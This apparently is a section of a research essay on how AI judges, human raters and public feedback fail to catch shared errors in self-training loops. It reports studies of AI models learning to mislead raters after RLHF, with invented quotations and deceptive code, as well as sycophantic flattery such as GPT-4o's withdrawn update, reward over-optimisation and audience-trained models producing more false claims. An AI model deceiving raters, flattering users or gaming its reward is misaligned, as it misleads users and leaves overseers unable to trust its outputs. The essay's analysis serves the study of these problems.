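Disagreement sampling misses errors that all the judges share. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are false. Sixty of those contain errors that all the judges share, and the judges disagree about the other 40, as well as about 90 true articles. If all 130 disputed articles go to accurate raters, the raters find the 40 disputed false articles and none of the 60 with shared errors. The developer then sees the judges agree on every article the raters haven't checked, although 60 of those articles are false.

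Checking 130 random articles instead would find only about 13 false ones, but about 8 of those would contain shared errors. A mixture is better than either. Checking 100 disputed articles would find about 31 of the disputed errors, and checking 30 random ones would give an 84% chance of finding at least one shared error. From that one error, the developer would learn that the judges' agreement isn't reliable.

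Choosing the most-viewed posts for checking protects readers more than it protects the next model's training data. Suppose 1,000 posts out of 100,000 receive half of all views. Checking those 1,000 covers half of all views, which is a good use of effort if the aim is to avoid misleading people. But if the next model trains on every post equally, 99% of its material is unchecked. Obscure subjects, where errors are least often contradicted, would also be checked least.

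### Measuring a bubble and breaking it

Random checks also make it possible to estimate how much of the pool is false. Human checks alone give an imprecise estimate unless there are many, and the AI judge alone gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the method uses a small set of cases with both human and AI verdicts to correct the judge's average bias.

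Suppose an AI judge reads 100,000 posts and calls 4% of them false. People then check 400 random posts. In 48 of them (12%), they find a false claim where the judge said true. In 8 (2%), they find the post true where the judge said false. The corrected estimate is:

false share = judge's figure + errors it missed − false alarms = 4% + 12% − 2% = 14%

The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

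1.96 × √((0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²) / 400) = 0.035

The false share is therefore about 14%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. Without the human checks, the developer would have believed 4%.

The judge's 100,000 verdicts add very little in this case. If the judge also called 4% of the 400 checked posts false, then people found 14% of them false, and the human verdicts alone would give a margin of 3.4 points. PPI++, a later version of the method, adjusts how much weight the judge's verdicts get and would give a margin of about 3.3. If the judge had missed errors in only 1% of the checked posts and raised false alarms in another 1%, the margin would be 1.4 points. The method corrects for a judge caught in a bubble, but it saves many labels only when the judge is already accurate.

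The 400 posts have to be a random sample. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work of this kind assumes that earlier answers don't influence which cases people see next, though newer extensions relax this assumption. If a developer sent only disputed posts to raters, the simple formula would give the wrong answer.

Measuring the false share with 400 checks hardly reduces it. The checks find 56 of the roughly 14,000 false posts, and deleting them would lower the false share from 14% to 13.95%. The estimate is also too rough to show slow growth. With a margin of 3.5 points on each estimate, the estimates from two rounds have to differ by about 5 points before the change is clear. In the earlier example with a human share of 5%, the false share would take eight or nine rounds to rise that much.

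Rare errors are even harder to find. If a particular false claim appears in one post in 10,000, ten of the 100,000 posts contain it, and 400 random checks have only a 4% chance of finding any of them. People would have to check about 26,000 posts for a 95% chance. The 14% estimate could be accurate even if all ten posts passed unnoticed into the next round.

A single discovery can still help a lot if the developer uses it to search for more errors. Once somebody has noticed the date 1912 and checked the plaque, a program can find every article about the bridge and correct the date, much as OpenAI searched its training data for goblins. The search has to catch paraphrases, which the keyword search in Usman and Williamson's agent forum failed to do. It also won't correct other false claims until someone finds them.

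### Why labels go out of date

The threshold and the corrected estimate both describe one generator and one judge at one time. When training changes the generator, the judge's rates can change too. If the generator learned to write the kind of false claims the judge tends to accept, and the judge in the first example came to accept 95% of false claims instead of 88%, the threshold would rise from 12% to 20%. A human share of 20%, which had been shrinking the bubble, would then only hold it steady.

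In RLHF, this problem is called reward over-optimisation. Training pushes the generator towards some outputs unlike any the raters saw. The reward model's predictions are less reliable for these outputs, and training reinforces the ones it rates too highly. Beyond some point, the predicted rating keeps rising while the rating people would give falls.

Suppose raters like articles with exact dates, and most of the exact dates they see are right. A reward model trained on their labels learns to score exact dates highly. After more training, the generator gives an exact date for every event, even those with no recorded date. The reward model scores these invented dates highly because of the old labels, although the raters never approved invented dates.

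The usual remedy is to collect new ratings on the latest model's outputs, retrain the reward model and train the generator again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a small language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between the answers in place of human raters, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers could therefore compare the smaller models' reward, which was used in training, with the larger model's reward, which it was supposed to match.

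In the first round, the true score fell sharply below zero when training had moved the model far from its starting point. By the fourth round, models that had moved equally far still had positive true scores. The gap between predicted and true scores narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after the third, and some over-optimisation remained with every method the researchers tried.

Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. A developer therefore needs to keep buying new labels and retain the earlier ones, although an old label can mislead if the rater was wrong.

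New labels helped less when the generator had already gone wrong. The most reliable approach was to restart from the original model in every round and train it with the improved reward model. When the researchers continued from the latest model, it over-optimised again in the second round and didn't recover, even though its reward model had newer labels. The experiments used small models and simulated raters, so the number of rounds may not carry over to large systems. Restarting can also help with a knowledge bubble, because an earlier model may still write 1921 some of the time, which gives a corrected judge a correct answer to approve.

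## What human raters get wrong

The human-share threshold in the previous section is based on the assumptions that raters accept 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and that their decisions bring in information from outside the loop. A rater who approves a well-written article about the bridge without checking the archive adds no information about the opening date. Neither does a rater who asks a chatbot, because its answer comes from inside the loop.

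### Models trained to win approval

The best-known experiment on this problem is now two model generations old and has since come into question. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, a small Llama 2 model answered a question about a story by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork saw the story, the options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

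The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests.

| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
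| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they weren't being lazy. In one reading case, the model backed a wrong answer with invented quotations full of statistics, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote.

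Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the stories had been cut off after a few hundred words during training. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could score arguments only on how they sounded. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. About a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text.

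They then repeated the training for the general reward, using a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the human study or the other two set-ups, so the raters' results are still neither confirmed nor refuted.

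Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that popular training software often truncates text, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read a long source. This is a poor defence of their original claim that the effect arises from standard RLHF. But in a loop that writes about obscure bridges, the generator and the reward model may well both lack the source, and the experiment is still a warning about that case. Wen and colleagues also found that models misled raters far less often when the reward depended on actual correctness.

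### What raters reward besides accuracy

Raters can prefer one text to another for its presentation, even when the two are equally accurate. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants read notes by a person and by an AI on language that demeans disabled people. They agreed with both about equally often when judging sentence by sentence, but 43.9% preferred the AI's notes overall and 23.4% preferred the person's. The paper attributes this difference to style and structure. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues found that people who reviewed AI-written feedback on coursework tended to judge it as a whole, while an AI reviewer separated the criteria more mechanically. Raters who judge articles as a whole may also give fluent ones higher marks for accuracy.

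Confident wording has a similar effect, and *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the problem in other languages as well as English. Training can reinforce such wording. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague hedges, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with selected truths).

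Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them or with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, and a slight preference among raters can produce a lot of it. Reward models usually assume that the odds of preferring one answer to another equal e raised to the difference in their rewards. If RLHF then optimises that reward fully, with a weight β on the penalty for moving away from the original model, the result is:

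new odds of agreeing = old odds × (raters' odds of preferring agreement)^(1/β)

Suppose users ask whether the bridge opened in 1912, and in 60% of comparisons raters prefer the answer that says yes (odds of 1.5). A model that agreed half the time before training would then agree 88% of the time with β = 0.2, and 98% with β = 0.1.

It is less certain that this explains sycophancy in real models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and says that evidence doesn't cleanly separate the causes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, so removing raters who disagree with the rest won't remove the bias. A majority vote won't remove it either, as with AI judges whose errors are correlated.

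Raters' preferences may not be very stable either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

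Ordinary rating software doesn't swap answers, so this isn't an error rate for preference data, but it does suggest that a rater's written reasons are weak evidence that the rater checked anything. Wu also reversed labels at random in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on it. With 10% of the labels reversed, their accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. Reversing labels on the 30% of pairs where the answers were closest in quality did far more damage than reversing the 30% where one answer was clearly better. Raters are also most likely to make mistakes on the close pairs.

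### Raters who ask a chatbot

Online platforms supply much of the paid human input for research, including AI alignment research, and their workers can easily consult a chatbot. Measured rates of chatbot use among these workers vary greatly.

| Source | Period | What it measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022 to February 2026 | Submissions on Prolific with help from ChatGPT | 1% |
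| Xu and Malkin | July to August 2025 | Respondents to one survey on Prolific | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | July to August 2025 | Respondents to the same survey on Mechanical Turk | 84% |

The 1% figure is the best measurement because Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed the behaviour directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a reputable platform. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, most did so rarely, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The share of submissions that were assisted didn't detectably rise over three years. The figure excludes other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, but it comes from weekly ChatGPT users, who probably use ChatGPT more than other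 workers do.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, inferred chatbot use from copying and pasting and from respondents' own admissions. Their survey asked for opinions about drones and included open-ended questions, which invite pasted text. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 41% of respondents had closely related internet addresses, so some of the 84% may have been a coordinated group rather than separate people. None of these studies measured raters hired for RLHF. A developer who uses a well-run platform can probably expect a low rate of chatbot use, but the rate depends heavily on the platform.

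Attempts to stop respondents from using AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific respondents not to use AI and detected no use. They detected it in four of another 50 who got no such request, a difference that chance could explain. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of respondents gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy, and 14% sent no keystroke records, perhaps because they had switched off the survey's scripts.

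Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision in studies known to forbid AI, so the risk of losing pay does little to deter workers from using it. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Prolific's AI detector doesn't screen these answers, and RLHF comparisons usually take this form. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across studies, because excluding the heaviest 5% of users would have cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%.

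Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed crowdworkers using chatbots. Most of the 44 had expected it, and the usual precautions were warnings and attention checks. Six of the 44 kept the suspect text in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

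A conscientious rater can also bring AI output into the loop by looking something up. Someone who searches for the bridge may find several AI-written pages that give the year as 1912 and approve the article in good faith. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that AI-assisted text is likely to appear in ordinary web data, but they don't measure how often people base their answers on it. Such lookups may matter more than pasted chatbot answers, because rules against using chatbots don't cover them and keystroke records wouldn't show them.

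### Time, sources and expertise

The raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task could consult the source but had only three minutes. A typical story runs to roughly 3,700 words, so someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through a fifth of it in that time. Even before RLHF, the raters misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers, while guessing between two options would give an error rate of 50%. The answer key came from people who worked without a time limit. However, the experiment didn't vary the raters' limit, so it can't show how much more accurate they would have been with more time.

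The right passage would probably help raters more than a long document. AI judges in Kumar and colleagues' tests found nearly all the same errors when given only the sentences closest to the claim, and people would save even more reading time. For the bridge, a photograph of the plaque next to the article would make the rater's job very easy, but someone would first have to find the photograph.

Even experts can miss many of the errors in an AI judge's assessments. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, then had experts review the assessments. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They often didn't act on their suspicions, revising their own ratings only slightly more often for planted errors (21%) than for correct assessments (17%).

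Task design also affects how many errors people miss. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested people who checked labels suggested by an AI. Some had to supply the right label whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors, presumably because each objection took more effort. Overall accuracy still rose from 66% to 68%, because they also changed fewer correct labels to wrong ones. This makes the dataset slightly more accurate but a bubble harder to break, because breaking it depends on catching errors. People with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate, mainly because they left fewer wrong labels in place.

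### Letting an AI critic help

An AI critique can direct a rater's limited time to the doubtful parts of an answer. Even a critique that is often wrong can help somewhat if the rater checks it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested people on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, where a small AI model was right 46.1% of the time. People who assessed the model's answers reached 53.1% accuracy, and those who assessed its critiques reached 56.3%, although the critiques themselves were right only about 48% of the time.

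In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors researchers had inserted into scientific papers, and several models together caught 83.3%. Human reviewers noticed different things from the models and were more concerned with novelty and the paper as a whole.

A critic's usefulness also depends on how often it flags true claims. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and that a critic flags 72% of the false claims and, hypothetically, 20% of the true ones. It then flags 72 false claims and 180 true ones. A rater can remove the 72 false claims by checking all 252 flagged claims against sources, which is about a quarter of the total. If the rater trusts the critic without checking, they will remove the 180 true claims too.

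Some false criticism is hard to recognise. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) gave AI reviewers the text of scientific papers without the figures, and some still made confident, specific complaints about the figures. A reader with the paper open could check such a complaint in seconds, but to check a critic's claim that a bridge opened in 1912, a rater would have to search the web and might find the same wrong pages.

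AI critiques can also make raters less independent. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who hadn't seen the critique, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four people and one paper, this could easily be chance, and the closer agreement might reflect better information. But if the critique anchored them, the four ratings contain little more human judgement than one. Having raters record a verdict before they see the critique would at least preserve their first opinion.

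### What worse raters do to the threshold

Human raters must decide a larger share of cases when they accept more false claims. The following figures use the AI judge that accepts 80% of true claims and 88% of false ones, and keep the raters' acceptance of true claims fixed at 90%.

| False claims that raters accept | Share of cases people must decide |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 12% |
| 50% | about 17% |
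| 70% | about 29% |
| 80% | about 44% |
| 90% | 100% |

The experts in *EduPanel* accepted 90% of correct assessments and 56% of planted errors. Raters with the same acceptance rates would have to decide about 19% of cases. In the last row, people no longer distinguish true claims from false ones, so even if they reviewed every case, they would only hold the false share steady.

Raters who pass their cases to a chatbot also raise the requirement. If the chatbot has the same acceptance rates as the AI judge, its decisions don't count as human ones, so the required share becomes 12% divided by the fraction of decisions that people make themselves. If chatbots make 1% of the decisions, the required share stays at about 12%. If they make 84%, as Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, it would be over 70%.

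For the bridge's date, the threshold was already 40% with the original raters. If raters rely on web pages that repeat the error, and approve 70% of the articles with the wrong date (1912) but only 60% of those with the right one (1921), no amount of their review will stop the error from spreading. Raters who check the town archive, and so approve every article with the right date and none with the wrong one, would lower the threshold to about 29%.

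## What feedback from public platforms adds and what it distorts

A paid rater who can't reach the town archive has no way to correct the bridge's opening date. But if a thousand people read the article online, one of them may walk past the plaque every day. This is the attraction of letting models post where the public reads, votes, replies and corrects, and then training the models on those reactions. In its plainest form, the proposal is that a model writes posts and comments for a forum such as LessWrong or Reddit, and its reward is the upvotes it gets. The loop would have four steps:

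1. The model writes a post and publishes it.
2. A program records the votes and replies for a fixed time.
3. The program turns them into a reward, for example by comparing the post's votes with the forum's average.
4. Training makes well-received kinds of post more likely, and the updated model writes the next ones.

Votes are harder to collect than rewards that a program computes. In Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote training, the model wrote 64 answers to every question, but no forum would allow 64 versions of a post. Moderators might also ban a new model for its bad posts before it had collected enough votes to improve. The same comment can do well in one thread and badly in another, because readers respond to the author's reputation and to what others have already written. If the reward is the total number of votes, a model that posts 1,000 dull comments averaging half a vote each would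 score higher than one that writes ten excellent posts with 20 votes each.

### Votes compared with paid ratings

| | Paid rating | Platform feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | As many judgements as the developer buys | Large on popular subjects, often none on obscure ones |
| Expertise | Known, if the developer recruits for it | Mostly unknown, though an expert may turn up |
| Delay | The developer can set a deadline | Hours to weeks, and a correction may come after most of the votes |
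| Selection | The developer chooses the cases and the raters | Readers choose what to read and whether to react |
| Cost | Wages | Volunteers' time, and harm to people who read false posts |

The biggest problem with using public feedback to correct a knowledge bubble is selection, because only some readers can spot an error and only some of those reply. Suppose one reader in 200 knows when the bridge opened, and one in ten of those would reply. The chance that somebody corrects the wrong date is then about 39% with 1,000 readers and 5% with 100. A lack of corrections is therefore weak evidence that an obscure claim is true.

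Even a correction may have no effect on training. If 50 readers upvote the article because they enjoyed it and one replies that the plaque says 1921, a reward that counts votes will still favour 1912. The reply contains the outside information, so the developer has to treat it differently from a vote.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

The most developed system of this kind is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm then decides which notes everyone sees under the post. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the scoring:

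predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful. The algorithm estimates all the terms together from the ratings, and the note's helpfulness is its score. The algorithm has no data on which raters are on the left or right, but Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the estimated viewpoints closely match political ideology, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right.

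In a hypothetical example, 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. All are equally generous, and μ is 0.4.

| | Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right | Average over all 100 raters | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.4 |

Note A wins a simple vote because most of the raters are on the left. The algorithm accounts for its popularity with them by giving it a slant of −0.4, which raises the predicted rating by 0.4 for raters on the left and lowers it by 0.4 for raters on the right. That leaves only 0.2 as helpfulness. Note B has no slant, so it keeps its full score.

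The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, so a note with few ratings stays near zero. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025, which found that X had published fewer than 10% of them.

Some evidence suggests that the published notes are accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. That study was done before AI writers joined and covers a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

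The scoring protects best against errors that divide the raters. Left-leaning and right-leaning people who search for the bridge will find the same web page, which gives the date as 1912 because of a typing mistake, and both will rate a note with that date as helpful. The note gets a high score because the two groups agree on it. AI judges from different companies have the same weakness when their errors are correlated.

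### Training a note writer on the ratings

Li and colleagues propose to train models on these ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various kinds of user would rate a draft. A program would combine the predictions into an expected helpfulness score, which would be the note-writing model's reward. As now, only people would rate the published notes. A related system, Supernotes, writes several candidate notes and uses a simulated jury of diverse raters to pick one. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), contributors rated its notes as significantly more helpful than the best human-written ones.

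Li and colleagues also warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished notes that win approval without being accurate. Better models could make this worse, because they could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. The paper also warns that notes could become bland to avoid offending anyone, that human writers could lose interest, and that there could be more notes than volunteers can rate.

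X has since built a similar system called Community Writer. Miller and colleagues, who work on it, say that it first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a note that X displays. Two models then research those posts and draft notes. One is a version of X's chatbot Grok further trained on what contributors had found helpful. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval. After a note goes to the raters, a program checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail.

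In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using 22% of the ratings. That is almost four times as many displayed notes per rating as all other writers combined. These figures come from the company's evaluation of its own product, and they measure approval rather than accuracy.

Almost every stage of the system selects for approval, which affects what gets corrected. In the largest of the system's four feeds of candidate posts, the first filter discarded 83% of posts, including about a quarter of those that had a displayed note written by a person. The filter also screens out posts with too few views for a note to attract about ten ratings, the practical minimum for displaying it, so a post about a small town's bridge would probably never get a note.

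The program could also delete a correct note too early. It can act after three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. If the first three raters all believe the year was 1912, the program might delete a note that correctly gives 1921 before anyone who knows the archive sees it.

### How AI-written notes have fared

Independent studies of AI-written notes have reached different results, depending on which notes they compared. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI-written notes and 8.9% of the human-written ones. AI writers needed 304 ratings per displayed note, and people needed 908. If a rating takes 30 seconds, volunteers spent about 2.5 hours per displayed AI note and 7.6 hours per displayed human note. But the two groups wrote about different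 posts, so these differences don't measure writing quality alone.

Li and Bakker compared AI-written and human-written notes on the same posts. Their own AI writer published 1,614 notes over three months, and X displayed 13.07% of them. X displayed 18.02% of the 1,332 human-written notes on those posts. The AI writer was at a disadvantage because X gave it access to a post only after enough users had flagged the post. Where a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note.

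In Li and Bakker's analysis of individual ratings, which run from 0 to 1, raters near the political centre scored AI-written notes about 0.10 higher than human-written ones. This advantage shrank towards both extremes, and faster on the right. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes still scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters also tended to describe the AI notes as less biased and better sourced. These results are good evidence that people across much of the political range like the AI notes, but they don't show how many of the notes were true.

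People can also correct an AI note in words. In X's Collaborative Notes, Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim improved the note's helpfulness score the most.

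This is closer to what could break a bubble, because a sentence such as "the plaque says 1921" identifies what to change and where to look. However, the finding on challenges is based on only 285 revisions and again measures helpfulness. X also displayed these joint notes less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone. De and colleagues identify a shortage of human participants as a key reason.

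### A competition score in place of votes

Some public platforms judge work against hidden answers. Kaggle, for example, hosts machine-learning competitions and scores the predictions that teams submit. In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) entered a system of AI agents in eight live competitions. The agents read code and discussions that other competitors had made public, proposed new approaches, and wrote and tested programs for up to 24 hours. On average they ranked above 92.6% of the human competitors. Their best result was 4th of 1,966 teams, and their weakest was 22nd of 167.

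CoMind starts from the most popular discussions and the best-performing public code, so the community supplies ideas. The final score depends on hidden answers, so popularity cannot raise it. In this experiment the score only measured the agents' performance, but a developer could also use such scores as a training reward.

Like other mechanical checks, a competition works only if somebody has already found the right answers. The score also covers only the predictions, so a winning entry can come with a false explanation of why it works.

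### When approval rewards the wrong thing

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI explained in a later post that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a passage from that post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

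Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the final reward is a weighted average of the two, training favours flattery once the ratings make up more than 37.5% of it. OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave the ratings, and it thought that changes to memory and to the freshness of the data may also have played a part.

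OpenAI's tests before launch had the same weakness as the reward. The company let a small number of users try the new model and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used it. Such ratings can't easily expose a model that has learned to win a thumbs-up. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the good results with users persuaded OpenAI to launch it.

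In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) directly tested competition for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members who chose between them. They then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In the variant below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the resulting text for false or misleading content.

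| Model and task | Comparisons won against the untrained model | False or misleading before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 false posts to 49 across 1,024 test articles. In one of these posts, the model changed the death toll of a bombing from the article's 78 to 80. Llama's false posts became less common on the same task, so competition doesn't always reduce accuracy. Some of the paired figures in the abstract come from different models or training methods. For example, the 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deception come from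 two versions of Llama.

The audience saw only the messages, so, like the blind judges in Kumar and colleagues' tests, it couldn't notice an invented number. El and Zou also showed pairs of sales texts to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Misleading pitches had become only 0.3 percentage points more common, so most of that preference must have had other causes. The experiment suggests that training for an audience that can't check facts tends to let more false claims through, even when those claims aren't the main reason the model succeeds.

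Public leaderboards for chatbots reward the same kind of success. Visitors typically ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, often on the Elo scale that chess uses:

odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating)/400)

If a leaderboard's visitors had voted like El and Zou's simulated audience, the trained Qwen, with its 57.5% success rate on social media, would have been rated about 53 points above the untrained version. The rating would not have shown that its false posts had almost tripled.

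Leaderboards can also mislead if a company tests many versions and publishes only the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Fresh votes on the chosen version would remove that error, but they wouldn't correct for any preference voters have for confident or flattering answers.

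### When the public repeats the models

All the benefits of a public platform depend on reactions from outside the loop. On Moltbook, agents vote openly, and bots can vote secretly on a forum meant for people. De and colleagues cite research showing that biased raters can manipulate Community Notes.

A simulation shows how a reward looks when only models vote. In Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025), *Learning to Make Friends*, language-model agents post, comment, and like or dislike one another's posts. One of their rewards imitates the human wish for attention:

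reward = (1 − β) × share of actions that are posts + β × feedback score

β sets how much feedback counts toward the reward. The feedback score is 0.88 if every other agent likes every post and 0.12 if they all dislike every post. If all the agents have learned the wrong date, 1912, a post that repeats it could score 0.88 and a correct one 0.12. The agents use the reward only as information for their next move, and their weights stay fixed, but a developer who trained on that reward would strengthen the error.

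Real people can have the same effect if they learn the claim from a model. Suppose 10% of a forum's users know the bridge opened in 1921, 5% believe 1912 and the rest have no idea. If everyone with a belief votes, the right date wins by two to one. AI-written articles then convince a fifth of the undecided users of the wrong date. Now 22% believe 1912 and 10% know the right date, so the wrong date wins by more than two to one. A check for bots would find nothing, because every vote comes from a real person with an honest opinion.

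Community Notes is becoming more exposed to this. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026. People still decide which notes X displays, but they may consult a model first. X's system treats questions such as "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a note. Grok may therefore have already replied to the post before a Grok model starts writing the note, and that model can search public posts on X. A rater who reads both will see two matching answers from closely related models. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

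AI answers may also reduce the number of people who take part. Indicator reports that the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch on the platform. The timing doesn't prove that Grok was the cause, and Indicator also describes a gradual decline in Community Notes overall. If fewer people write and rate notes, there will be less human judgement available for the growing number of AI notes that depend on it.

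Li and colleagues recommend checking that each rater is a distinct person, limiting any one account's influence, and detecting coordinated groups. These measures work against bots and organized campaigns, but they can't make a rater's judgment independent again once that person has learned the wrong date from a chatbot.

### Consent and limits on posting

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers showed in 2025 how badly people can react to being part of such a system. The researchers posted AI-generated content on Reddit to test how well it could persuade users, without asking for their consent. Schneider and colleagues recount that many people publicly condemned the experiment for crossing ethical and legal boundaries.

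Training on public reactions raises the same problem and may continue for much longer. A model has to publish a false claim to learn that readers reject it. At the reply rate in the earlier bridge example, an average of 2,000 people would read the wrong date before one corrected it. If the subject were a medicine, some of those readers could come to harm.

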